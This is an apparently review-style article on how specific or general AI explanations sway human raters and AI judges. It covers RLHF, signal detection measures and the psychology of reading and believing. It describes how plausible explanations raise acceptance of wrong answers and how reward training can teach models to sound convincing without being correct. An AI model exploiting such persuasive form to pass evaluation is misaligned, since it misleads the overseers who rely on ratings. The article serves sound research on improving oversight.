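# How the form of AI explanations affects human evaluators' judgements of answers

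## What do evaluators judge when an AI explains its answer?

An evaluator is a person who judges whether an AI system's answer is correct or good. AI companies pay some evaluators, called raters, to score or compare their models' outputs. Other evaluators are experts who check AI work in their own field, such as a dermatologist reviewing a program's diagnosis of a skin lesion. Many are ordinary users deciding whether to act on a chatbot's reply. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually add an explanation to their answers. An explanation here means text that supports the answer, whether or not it reflects how the model produced that answer.

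A general explanation relies on a rule, principle or category that covers many cases, while a specific explanation relies on details of the case, such as names, numbers, quotations or events. Specific explanations might help evaluators, because a false detail can expose a bad answer. They might also mislead evaluators, because details look like evidence even to a reader who never checks them.

The effect of an explanation on evaluators depends partly on what one measures. An evaluator may like an explanation because it is clear or thorough, believe the answer more firmly after reading it, or become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These effects don't always occur together. A reader can enjoy a clear explanation and still reject the answer, and an explanation that makes every answer more believable doesn't help her tell which answers are right.

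Evaluators' ratings often blur the difference between an answer that satisfies them and one that is right. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators scored answers over three rounds. They tended to judge quality by how dense an answer was and how many references it had, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. Even when they all gave the same score, their reasons differed. High scores from these evaluators are good evidence that the answers satisfied them, but much weaker evidence that the answers were right.

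### How ratings test and train models

A developer can test a model by asking evaluators to mark a sample of its answers and reporting the share they accept. The reliability of that figure depends on how well the evaluators mark.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the same kind of judgement into a training signal. In the usual version, evaluators see two or more outputs for one request and choose the best. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjusts the original model so that its outputs earn high predicted scores. A limited number of human judgements can thus guide a very large number of training steps. But the reward depends on whatever influenced the evaluators' choices, so the model may learn to be convincing rather than correct. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask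 what human feedback signals measure. They point out that psychologists have documented systematic distortions in how people compare options, but that researchers have rarely applied this work to the rating of open-ended text.

### When the model knows more than the evaluator

Part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, addresses the hardest version of the evaluator's task, in which the model has more expertise than the human raters and any AI assistant that helps them. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda describes a model that produces text, code or actions. The quality of these outputs has a true value that someone could in principle find out, though perhaps not at once. Raters express preferences about the outputs, and developers use those preferences to align the model's behaviour with what people want.

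AISI gives the example of a model writing a program for judges who cannot tell from reading the code whether or how it will run. These judges have to rely on something else, most obviously the model's explanation. AISI notes that non-experts can judge the trustworthiness of an expert's message from surface features such as its tone, confidence or crispness, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. Such signals would be useful as long as they correlate with accuracy. Training on ratings could weaken that correlation, because a model can learn the tone without becoming more accurate.

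The agenda is mainly about systematic error. Raters have limited attention, idiosyncratic prior beliefs, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Unrelated mistakes by a hundred raters mostly cancel when a developer pools the ratings, but if one style of explanation sways all hundred in the same direction, pooling doesn't remove the error and training passes it on to the model. AISI wants researchers to test remedies such as weighting ratings by the rater's confidence and letting raters question the model. The Alignment Project, an international fund of over £15 million, lists the same questions among the research it wants to support.

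### Four meanings of "specific"

Writers use "specific" to mean at least four different things, so we need to define the word before asking whether specific explanations sway evaluators. A small geographical mistake illustrates the differences between these meanings.

Suppose someone asks an AI whether Los Angeles or Reno, Nevada, is further west, and the AI answers Los Angeles. The answer is wrong. The mistake is easy to make because most of California is west of Nevada, but the Californian coast slants so far south-east that Los Angeles is east of Reno. A general explanation for the wrong answer would be that coastal cities are west of inland ones, which is a decent rule of thumb in the western United States but doesn't hold for these two cities.

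The AI could make this explanation more concrete without making it more specific. Concreteness is the degree to which words refer to things that people can perceive. "Cities with surf and beaches lie west of cities in the desert" is more concrete than the sentence about coastal and inland cities, but it is still a rule about many cities and contains no fact about either of the two in question. Linguists treat concreteness and specificity as separate variables. *Word Ladders* (2024), which describes a mobile application for collecting data on word meanings, contrasts "banana" with "belief" for concreteness and "banana" with "food" for specificity. The two properties don't always go together, though the paper notes that researchers often assume they do. *Specifying Genericity through Inclusiveness and Abstractness Continuous Scales* (2024) scores words in context from 0 to 1 on how inclusive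 their meaning is and on how abstract it is. In a sentence about how "my mind" took something as a challenge, "mind" refers to one particular thing that nobody can see or touch, and it scores 0.01 for inclusiveness and 0.64 for abstractness. In a sentence about what substance dualists believe of "the mind", it scores 0.87 and 0.90.

The AI could instead add detail, such as that Los Angeles is on the Pacific and Reno is beyond the Sierra Nevada. Both statements are true, but they only apply the general rule to the two cities and give no independent reason to trust it. An evaluator who checks the statements will find that they are correct and may become more confident in a false answer.

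A concrete example is a single described instance that supports a claim. For instance, San Francisco is on the coast and lies west of Reno. This is also true, and it shows that the rule holds in one case, but the evaluator still has to decide whether Los Angeles resembles San Francisco in the respect that matters. It does not, because the coast slants and Los Angeles is much further down it.

Finally, the AI could offer evidence tied to the case, here the two longitudes. Los Angeles lies at about 118.2° W and Reno at about 119.8° W, so Reno, with the larger number, is further west. An AI that defends the wrong answer must either leave the longitudes out or misstate them, and an evaluator with an atlas can catch a misstatement in a minute. The longitudes are a checkable detail, meaning that the evaluator can test them with the time and sources at hand and that their failure would count against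 the answer. The location of Los Angeles on the Pacific is just as easy to look up, but it isn't a checkable detail in this sense, because the check comes out the same whether the answer is right or wrong. An evaluator with no atlas and only thirty seconds to spare couldn't test the longitudes either, so false ones would look as good as true ones.

Real explanations mix these forms, often within a single sentence. Experiments tend to vary one or two of them, so a result about vivid wording is weak evidence about whether evaluators benefit from figures they can look up.

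### Discrimination and the acceptance criterion

If evaluators accept more right answers once an AI explains itself, the explanations may have helped them see which answers were right, or may have made them more willing to accept any answer. Telling these apart requires both the hit rate (H), which is the share of right answers that evaluators accept, and the false acceptance rate (F), which is the share of wrong answers that they accept. Some papers call F the false positive or false-alarm rate. It is also the simplest measure of overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong.

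Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, combines the two rates. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the reasoning. Applied to an evaluator, it runs like this. Each answer creates some impression of support in the evaluator's mind. The impression varies from answer to answer, but if the evaluator has any ability at the task, right answers produce a stronger one on average. She accepts an answer when the impression passes a certain level, her acceptance criterion. Discrimination is the distance between the average impression that right answers make and the average that wrong answers make, in units of standard deviation:

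d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The position of the criterion is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the evaluator cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative c means she leans towards accepting answers, a positive c means she leans towards rejecting them, and a c of zero means she leans neither way.

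The percentage of correct judgements depends both on how well people can tell two kinds of item apart and on how readily they say "yes". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives the example of two people taking a memory test on faces, half of which they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. Both have a d′ of about 2, meaning they distinguish old faces from new about equally well, but they score 84% and 74% correct because the second person says "yes" more readily. Stanislaw and Todorov give a similar example from the courtroom, where the judge's definition of reasonable doubt changes how willing jurors are to convict but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent.

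Explanations could make evaluators more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. In a hypothetical example, evaluators accept 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones without explanations, but 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones with them.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 70% | 85% |
| False acceptance rate F | 40% | 60% |
| z(H) | 0.524 | 1.036 |
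| z(F) | −0.253 | 0.253 |
| Discrimination d′ | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Criterion c | −0.14 | −0.64 |
| Accuracy of judgements if 70% of answers are right | 67% | 71.5% |
| Accuracy of judgements if 40% of answers are right | 64% | 58% |

The evaluators' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) stays at about 0.78, but they accept answers more readily, with their criterion falling by half a standard deviation. With explanations, their accuracy rises from 70% to 85% on right answers and falls from 60% to 40% on wrong ones. The effect on their overall accuracy therefore depends on how many of the answers are right. If 70% are right, overall accuracy rises from 67% to 71.5%. If only 40% are right, it falls from 64% to 58%. The gains and losses balance when about 57% are right. An experimenter who uses mostly right answers could therefore report that explanations help, while one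 who uses mostly wrong answers could report that they harm, even if the evaluators behave identically in both experiments.

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) gives a general version of this warning: when one kind of item dominates a test, a bias towards one response can produce high accuracy by itself. The problem is worst where errors are rare, and AISI expects human auditors of AI systems to review material that is nearly all fine. If 95% of the answers are right, the invented explanations raise evaluators' accuracy from 69.5% to almost 83%, but they also raise the share of errors that evaluators miss from 40% to 60%.

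The shift also distorts what a developer learns about the model. When 40% of the answers are right, evaluators accept 52% of all answers without explanations and 70% with them, so the model appears to have improved by 18 points even though its answers are the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a correction for the same bias in AI judges, using a set of answers with known labels to estimate the judge's two error rates. In terms of H and F, the true share of right answers is the accepted share minus F, divided by H minus F. With the rates that hold when explanations are present, this gives (70 − 60) / (85 − 60), or 40%, which is the correct figure. But a developer who had estimated the rates on answers without explanations would calculate (70 − 40) / (70 − 40), or 100%.

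The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of right and wrong answers both follow a normal curve with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption of equal spread as particularly doubtful in some tasks. Testing it requires evaluators to give graded ratings, not just accept or reject answers. If the spreads differ, d′ can change merely because the criterion has moved. A fall in c is also ambiguous, because the two rates look the same whether evaluators demand less support once they see an explanation or the explanation adds the same amount of apparent support to right and wrong answers.

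### The same pattern in AI judges, and a different one in people

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges instead of people, and one experiment on such judges closely resembles the invented case. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The main set had 84 right answers and 96 wrong ones. The researchers changed only the explanation that accompanied each answer. With a plain justification, the average share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose from 57.6% to 70.3%, and the share of right answers rose from 76.7% to 87.4%. The criterion moved by −0.39 on average, while mean discrimination showed no clear change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so accuracy alone would have given little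 sign that the judges were accepting more wrong answers.

Cai and colleagues found that judges became more accepting only when the explanation supported the answer at hand. The judges leaned slightly towards rejection when given empty text shaped like an explanation, and strongly towards rejection when given reasoning from another question. This is not quite a comparison between specific and general explanations, because the empty text stated no rule or principle that could have supported the answer. However, two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations.

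People may not respond as these models do. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using signal detection to study how well people catch inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When the AI's advice contradicted their own judgement, people took it 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong. Using the formulas above, these pooled rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6. People discriminated poorly, like the invented evaluators, but they leaned towards rejecting the advice.

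The task probably explains part of the difference. Someone who has already reached a view has something to defend, whereas a rater who sees an unfamiliar question and the AI's answer at the same time may have no view of her own. Four of the ten datasets also included conditions in which the AI explained its advice, and Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in either discrimination or the criterion in those conditions. Several of those explanations were highlighted words or heatmaps, which are very different from the fluent paragraphs a chatbot writes.

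## How do readers process specific and general statements?

Evaluators form their impression of an answer while reading the explanation, so the errors they notice depend partly on how people process text. The psychologist Walter Kintsch developed the construction-integration model, which describes how readers get from printed words to an idea of what a text is about. Later researchers added an account of how readers check new statements against what they already know.

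### From words to a mental model

*Validating a Reading Comprehension Assessment for College Students* describes three levels in Kintsch's model of reading comprehension. The surface structure is the words and grammar. The textbase is the ideas in the text, which the reader connects with one another. The situation model combines those ideas with the reader's background knowledge. *Training Inference Making Skills Using a Situation Model Approach Improves Reading Comprehension* describes the situation model as a representation of the state of affairs rather than of the text itself. Suppose an AI wrongly answers that Los Angeles is further west than Reno, and explains that Los Angeles is on the Pacific coast while Reno is inland beyond the Sierra Nevada. The reader's situation model might be a rough mental map, with the ocean on the left, Los Angeles at its edge and Reno off to the right.

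Readers build these levels in repeated cycles. *Comprehensibility of gender-fair language in German-language video lectures* describes how a reader turns the words into propositions, which assign a property to an object or relate objects to each other. The propositions activate associations in long-term memory, and the reader automatically fills gaps. The explanation about the coast leaves a large gap by omitting that the coast would have to run roughly north to south. A reader whose mental map has a straight coast supplies the premise without noticing, and the wrong conclusion then follows.

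A reader needs only knowledge of the language to notice a misspelt name or a garbled sentence at the surface level. She can notice a contradiction between two sentences in the textbase if she still remembers the first when she reaches the second. She can notice a false claim or a missing premise only in the situation model, and only if she knows something about the subject. She may never build that model. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* notes that a textbase is enough for shallow comprehension, so an evaluator could repeat the Reno explanation accurately without checking it against a map or her own knowledge of geography. Background knowledge matters most in scientific text, according to *From eye movements to scanpath networks*, and a lay evaluator is likely to have least of it there.

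### Noticing an error, and being aware of it

Psychologists call the checking of new statements validation. *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* describes an experiment in which people read that Mary is a strict vegetarian and, a few sentences later, that she orders a cheeseburger. Readers slow down at sentences like the second one. A current theory, the RI-Val model, explains this with three processes that run automatically and in parallel. A new sentence reactivates related material in memory, and the reader links the two and then compares them for consistency. The comparison is a simple match of features and can continue after the reader has moved on to the next sentence.

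Readers process statements about familiar facts very quickly. Researchers can track this with the N400, an electrical brain response that, according to *Regression analyses of event-related brain potentials*, peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the context gives the reader less help with the word's meaning. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* summarises an experiment in which Hagoort and colleagues showed people sentences about Dutch trains, which are yellow. Readers detected the false statement that the trains are white as quickly as the nonsensical statement that they are sour. Both produced a larger N400 than the true statement, and the nonsensical one produced the largest.

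Readers take longer to register implausible statements than impossible ones. *Effects of world knowledge on the prediction of upcoming verbs* reports an eye-tracking study in which participants read about a man using a strainer to drain spaghetti, a blow-dryer to dry it or a photo to blackmail it. Their eyes lingered immediately on the impossible blackmail, while the implausible blow-dryer had a somewhat delayed effect. An AI's mistakes are more likely to be implausible than impossible.

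Readers can spot an error as they read only if they already know the relevant fact. Someone who knows what colour Dutch trains are can catch a false statement about it in under half a second. But a reader who never learned Reno's longitude can't compare a false figure with anything she remembers, so she won't notice the error unless she decides to look the figure up, which takes far longer.

Readers may slow down at an error without being aware of it. Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, asked 180 people to read 20 short stories one sentence at a time and mark whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. In the inconsistent version of one story, two men in a park watch others play a card game, and later one of them wants to go back to the chess game. Participants caught only 57% of the contradictions, even though they had seen an example and knew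 that the task was to find them. The study replicated earlier work by Singer and colleagues, in which readers missed nearly half of the contradictions, even though an experiment with the same stories showed that people read the contradictory sentences more slowly.

Participants correctly passed 96% of the matching sentences that did not contradict the story. If passing a sentence as consistent counts as accepting it, these pooled rates give a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about −0.8. Readers could tell consistent and inconsistent sentences apart quite well, but they leaned heavily towards acceptance. They had some reason to, since only about one sentence in thirty was inconsistent, and evaluators who check mostly correct material have the same reason to lean towards acceptance.

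Forgetting doesn't explain all the misses. In a later memory test on the contradictory stories, participants picked the detail they had read first, such as the card game, about 70% of the time. They had caught only 57% of the contradictions, so some of them had probably remembered the card game and still missed the contradiction in the sentence about chess. Participants caught 58% of contradictions when a picture illustrated the first detail and 56% when there was no picture, a difference that was not statistically significant. In two further experiments, the conflicting detail appeared only in a picture, and readers missed even more contradictions.

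Readers also miss errors that they know enough to catch. In the "Moses illusion", people answer a question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know that Noah built it. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that in the original experiment by Erickson and Mattson, participants gave the mistaken answer to 52.3% of such questions, despite having the relevant knowledge and a warning that some questions might be distorted. When the experimenters put the wrong name at the start of a sentence and asked whether it was true or false, the error rate fell to 26.5%. Both the name's position and the task had changed, so the experiment doesn't show which of them reduced the errors.

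The Moses illusion fits the idea that readers check a word by comparing its features with those of the word they expect. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures, so they are similar enough to pass a quick comparison. By the same reasoning, an AI's false detail should be hardest to notice when it closely resembles the true one, such as when an explanation names another drug from the same family as the correct drug.

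### How beliefs affect the check

Readers check new statements against their beliefs as well as their knowledge. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, gave 73 German students 56 claims on 14 controversial topics, such as biofuels and vegan diets for children. Half the claims were true. The students first indicated which side they favoured on each topic, then had to decide as quickly as possible whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of claims they accepted, with d′ and c calculated from those shares.

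| | Claim fits the reader's belief | Reader has no preference | Claim conflicts with the reader's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 86% | 66% | 58% |
| False claims accepted | 56% | 47% | 37% |
| Discrimination d′ | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Criterion c | −0.62 | −0.17 | +0.07 |

The students were poor at telling true claims from false ones in every column. Their criterion shifted by almost 0.7 of a standard deviation depending on whether a claim fitted their beliefs, a larger shift than explanations produced in the previous section's invented example. Discrimination was best for claims that fitted their beliefs, which may be because some of those beliefs rested on real knowledge. However, Abendroth and Richter found the same overall pattern in a later experiment with 226 people, in which they also measured what participants knew about each claim.

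These judgements took about 0.4 seconds per word for correct answers, or roughly six seconds for a claim of average length. Richter and Maier's two-step model of validation describes what a reader can do with more time. The fast, passive check comes first. If it finds a conflict, she may then think the matter through deliberately, but only if her goals make the effort worthwhile. An error that fits her beliefs passes the first check without raising a conflict, so she has no reason to begin the slower one.

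Doubts about the source may not help much at this stage. *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* reports experiments in which the source's expertise affected reading times only when a statement conflicted with what readers knew. Readers still rated statements that agreed with their knowledge as less plausible afterwards if the source had little expertise. An evaluator who distrusts AI may likewise read a plausible error without slowing down and apply her distrust only when she judges the answer.

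### Does understanding a statement mean believing it?

Descartes held that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. Spinoza held that understanding a statement already involves believing it, and that rejecting it takes further effort. If Spinoza was right, a tired or hurried evaluator will tend to keep believing what she has read.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found evidence for Spinoza's view in 1990. They showed people statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A tica is a fox", for eight seconds each, followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials participants had to respond quickly to a tone, which interrupted them as they took in whether the statement was true. Later they tried to recall which statements had been true. For true statements, they were right 55% of the time without an interruption and 58% with one. For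 false statements, interruptions reduced accuracy from 55% to 35%. Gilbert concluded that people believe a statement as they understand it and then have to "unbelieve" it, which the tone had stopped participants from doing.

*Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) argues that the result might depend on the choice of statements. Learning that a tica isn't a fox tells a reader nothing about what it is, so she has to remember the original sentence with a mental note that it was false. An interruption can easily make her lose the note. But some statements are informative when false. Learning that someone does not own a television suggests something about him, and a reader can remember that directly.

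In the first experiment, 20 students saw faces paired with statements of both kinds. Interruptions made the students misremember false statements as true when the falsehood was uninformative, but made no difference when it was informative. The second experiment measured how quickly 16 students recognised a word such as "optimist" after reading that a person thinks things turn out for the best. They took 626 milliseconds if they knew the statement was true, 698 if they didn't yet know, and 721 if they knew it was false. If people automatically believed whatever they understood, the first two times should have been the same.

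Hasson and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on the claim that people can never suspend belief, but they are small. The second experiment also had no unrelated statement for comparison. It shows that the students treated an unverified statement differently from one they knew to be true, but it can't rule out that they partly believed the unverified one.

The distinction between informative and uninformative falsehoods may matter more to evaluators than the philosophical question. Many of the details in a specific explanation are uninformative when false. If an evaluator learns that a study did not have 412 participants, she still does not know how many it had, and under time pressure she may later remember 412. By contrast, learning that Los Angeles is not west of Reno tells her that Reno is west of Los Angeles.

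Even without an interruption, readers can accept errors that contradict what they know. Abendroth and Richter describe an experiment by Fazio and colleagues in which participants answered general-knowledge questions and, two weeks later, read stories containing plausible errors about the same facts. When they answered the questions again, they took the errors to be true even where they had known the right answer.

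### Why people accept general statements so easily

General explanations often rely on generics, which are statements about a kind of thing with no word such as "all" or "most" to specify how many cases they cover. Examples are "Ducks lay eggs" and "coastal cities are west of inland ones". How often a generic is true doesn't fully determine whether people accept it. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* that people accept "Lions have manes" but reject "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes.

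Ryu and colleagues measured two things that could explain this. Prevalence (P) is how likely people think it is that a member of the kind has the property, from 0 to 100. Cue validity (C) is how likely they think it is that something with the property belongs to the kind, from −3 to +3. A mane is a good sign that an animal is a lion, and being male is not. A separate group of people rated how acceptable each generic was (A), also from −3 to +3. For the 64 generics that gave a kind some feature, the ratings followed this equation:

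A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

According to the equation, a property that only 10% of a kind have and that does not distinguish the kind (C = 0) gets a rating of about −1.4, which is a rejection. If an equally rare property is highly distinctive (C = 2.5), the rating rises to about +1.2, nearly as high as the +1.4 for an undistinctive property that 80% have. This is why people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria", though few mosquitoes do.

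Prevalence and cue validity together account for 55% of the variation in people's ratings, so other factors also matter. People reject "Humans are over three years old", which is true of nearly everyone, apparently because it doesn't express anything characteristic of humans. Cimpian and colleagues found that people accept generics about dangerous properties at lower prevalence, though later work by Hermans and colleagues suggests that this holds only at intermediate prevalence.

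After accepting a generic on thin evidence, people may apply it widely. Abassy and colleagues cite experiments by Leslie and colleagues in which people went on to accept "All ducks lay eggs", although drakes and ducklings don't. A general explanation could mislead an evaluator in the same way. She might accept that coastal cities are west of inland ones because San Francisco and Seattle come to mind, and then assume the rule holds for Los Angeles.

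Validation offers little protection here because generics tolerate exceptions. A reader who knows of an inland city west of a coastal one can still believe the generic, just as she can believe that ducks lay eggs while knowing that drakes don't. The error lies in applying the rule to this pair of cities, and to catch it she needs to know something about the pair. A general explanation gives her no figure that might prompt her to look up the cities.

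Language models, which write these explanations and increasingly judge them, may accept generics even more readily than people do. In another study that Abassy and colleagues cite, Peters and colleagues found that models rated generics about scientific findings as more generalisable and more credible than people did.

### Why concrete text is easier to read and remember

In many experiments, people recognise concrete words such as "chair" faster and more accurately than abstract words such as "truth", and recall them better. The advantage extends to whole sentences. *How to systematically and quantifiably remove meaning?* (Proschinger Åström and Hintze, 2026) reviews studies in which people classified concrete sentences faster than abstract ones and left out abstract sentences more often when recalling what they had read.

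*Strength of perceptual experience predicts word processing performance better than concreteness* (Connell and Lynott, 2012) describes the two main explanations for the advantage of concrete words. Allan Paivio's dual coding theory proposes that people store concrete ideas as both words and images, but abstract ideas mainly as words. A person can picture religion only indirectly, perhaps by thinking of a church. Context availability theory, from Paula Schwanenflugel and colleagues, attributes the advantage to how easily people can think of a setting for a word. It proposes that concrete words have strong links to a narrow range of situations, while abstract words have weak links to many. Unlike dual coding theory, it predicts that the advantage should disappear when people can think of a context for an abstract word as easily as for a concrete one, and in some experiments it did.

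In other experiments, the advantage of concrete words reversed. Kousta and colleagues controlled statistically for many other properties of words and found that people recognised abstract words faster. Pexman and colleagues found an advantage for abstract words when people judged whether words named something to eat or drink. Connell and Lynott suspected that concreteness ratings were a poor measure of what people can perceive. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how strongly people experience something by hearing, "noisy" scored 4.95, yet its concreteness rating was only 293 on a scale from 100 to 700. The strength of a word's main sensory association was a better predictor than its concreteness rating of how quickly and accurately people processed the word.

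Much of this research also ignored specificity. Lamarra, Villani and Bolognesi (2025), in *Specificity effect in concrete/abstract semantic categorization task*, chose 120 Italian words that included both general and specific words of each type, such as "mammal" (concrete and general) and "euphoria" (abstract and specific). Ratings of concreteness and specificity correlated only weakly (r = 0.29). The researchers then asked 44 students to decide whether each word was concrete or abstract. Responses took about a second on average, but were about 65 milliseconds faster for each extra point of concreteness on a five-point scale and about 48 milliseconds faster for each extra point of specificity. Lamarra and colleagues suggest that a general word such as "substance" brings many different examples to mind, whereas "aspirin" brings only one.

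But the advantage of specific words depends on the task. When 43 students only had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word, neither property had a significant effect. In Iliev and Axelrod's analysis of over 40,000 English words, people recognised more specific words more slowly. So there is fair evidence that specific words are easier when people have to think about their meaning, but it comes from isolated words and differences of a twentieth of a second. An explanation full of specific but unfamiliar names could easily be harder to read than a plain general rule.

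### How ease of reading affects judgement

Processing fluency is the ease people feel when they read or understand something, and they use it as evidence about other things, such as whether a statement is true. Reber and Schwarz found in 1999 that people were more likely to judge statements true when the print contrasted strongly with its background. Repeating a statement has a similar effect, known as the truth effect, because the statement is easier to process the second time. Concrete wording might also raise truth ratings by making statements easier to process.

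Changes in ease seem to matter more than absolute ease. In a later version of the experiment with print, high contrast made a statement seem truer only if the preceding statements had been harder to read. Similarly, Dechêne and colleagues found that people rated repeated statements as truer when the list also included new statements, but not when every statement was a repeat.

Expectations work in the same way. In another experiment, participants produced either two or eight arguments about whether people should be allowed to vote online. Two are easier to find, and people are normally more persuaded after finding two arguments in favour than after struggling to find eight. Earlier tasks had led some participants to expect this one to be hard and others to expect it to be easy. The usual effect appeared only when the ease or difficulty was unexpected. One likely reason is that sudden difficulty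 may indicate a change in the situation, while constant ease gives readers little information about any single statement. Absolute ease may still have some influence, but this is hard to test because any text that an experimenter makes easier is also easier than whatever came before it.

The effect of an easy-to-read explanation on evaluators should therefore depend on the other explanations they read. A rater who reads fifty equally polished explanations in a row learns little from their polish. But when she compares outputs for RLHF, she can readily notice if one is easier to read than another.

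### When readers think they have understood

Fluency can also make readers believe they have understood something when they have not, which psychologists call the "illusion of knowing". *The Illusion of Knowing in Metacognitive Monitoring* notes that the illusion typically appears in judgements people make immediately after learning, because the material is still in working memory. Raters usually give their scores at that point too. A rater who can still repeat each step of an explanation has a good textbase, and may mistake it for an understanding of the subject. Contradictions she missed give her no reason to feel confused, so they don't alert her to the mistake.

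Interesting but irrelevant material, which educational psychologists call seductive details, may make this worse. For example, an explanation of why Los Angeles is supposedly west of Reno might add that early film-makers came to the city for its sunshine. This is easy to picture but irrelevant to the question. Such details may draw evaluators' attention away from the main points, such as which way the coast slants, or lead them to build their mental model around the wrong subject, such as film-making.

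## Do people rate specific explanations as better?

A reader can follow an explanation easily and still think it is poor, perhaps because it is vague or goes off topic. Philosophers disagree about how much detail a good explanation should contain, and some think less is better. Psychologists have found that, on the whole, ordinary people don't share that view.

### How much detail belongs in an explanation?

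Strevens (2011), in *Depth*, argues that an explanation should include only the causes that determine whether an event occurs, not those that merely affect how it occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates his method with a window broken by a brick. The method starts with a complete physical account of the causes, then removes each statement or replaces it with a weaker one, as long as what remains still guarantees that the window breaks. The brick's exact angle affects where the cracks run, but the window would have broken anyway, so the angle is left out.

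Strevens applies the same standard to science. Under Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas rises in proportion as its volume shrinks, and the usual explanation assumes that gas molecules are infinitely small and never collide. They do collide, but the gas would obey the law either way. Strevens thinks the false assumption is useful because it communicates that collisions don't matter here.

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel had a more practical objection to detail, and called overly detailed explanations "too true to be good". Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues (2017), in *Concreteness and abstraction in everyday explanation*, illustrate his objection with a car accident. "The car was going too fast" explains many accidents, while "The car was going too fast and the driver wore a red shirt" explains only those in which the driver wore a red shirt, and doesn't help prevent the next one.

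Garfinkel also thought that every why-question implies a contrast. A talk by Bechlivanidis and colleagues, with the same title as their paper, gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who told a reporter that he robbed banks "because that's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the reporter presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything. A detail that is irrelevant to one contrast may be essential to another. Stephen Turner, in his review of Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation*, worries that this makes the standard too loose, since even a silly explanation might fit some contrast.

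Other philosophers regard missing detail as a loss. Peter Railton accepted abstraction only as a compromise with what people can know and say. Carl Craver criticised a famous model of the nerve impulse as a "mechanism sketch" because it gave a role to channels in the cell membrane without specifying the molecular mechanism that opens and closes them. Elliott Sober argued that the worst one can say of extra detail is that it explains too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives smoking and lung cancer as a counterexample. Each carcinogen in smoke accounts for only some cases, whereas "smoking" covers most of them and names what doctors want people to stop doing.

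In *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, Clarke argues that philosophers who praise abstraction only appear to agree, because they have four different varieties of it in mind.

### Exact figures and irrelevant facts

Bechlivanidis and colleagues tested whether people's ratings follow the advice of Garfinkel and Strevens. They gave 61 people a made-up newspaper report of a landslide, and another 61 a report of a poor strawberry harvest. Each person rated three explanations on sliders from "poor" to "excellent". For the landslide, the "concrete" explanation repeated figures from the report: sandy particles 2/64 of an inch across, vegetation on 13% of the hill and a slope of 37 degrees. The "abstract" explanation described the same causes as fine particles, sparse vegetation and a steep slope. The "irrelevant" explanation added three facts to the concrete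 one: the sand was light brown, the plants were inedible and the hill was five miles north of a festival site. The concrete and abstract explanations differ more in specificity than in concreteness, since a 37-degree slope is no easier to picture than a steep one.

People rated the concrete explanation above the abstract one in both studies, with an effect size (d) of 0.47 for the landslide and 0.53 for the strawberries. Here d is the average difference between a person's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of that difference, and is unrelated to d′, the measure of discrimination. If the differences follow a normal curve, about seven in ten people rated the concrete version higher.

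The irrelevant facts didn't detectably lower participants' ratings of the explanations, even though participants recognised that they were irrelevant. When later asked what had caused the landslide, participants rated the colour of the sand and the other extra facts far below the real causes. They also rated the slope's steepness as at least as much a cause as its 37-degree angle. Their ratings of the explanations therefore didn't match their own views about the causes.

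People don't seem to have preferred the figures because they showed more exactly how the landslide happened. When the researchers asked what had affected the particular way it happened, participants rated the figures no higher than the vaguer descriptions. The mere presence of numbers doesn't seem to explain the preference either. In a further experiment, the abstract explanation included ranges, such as "low temperature (0–5 degrees Celsius)", and its ratings stayed the same. It is harder to rule out that people preferred the concrete explanations because they repeated the report's own figures.

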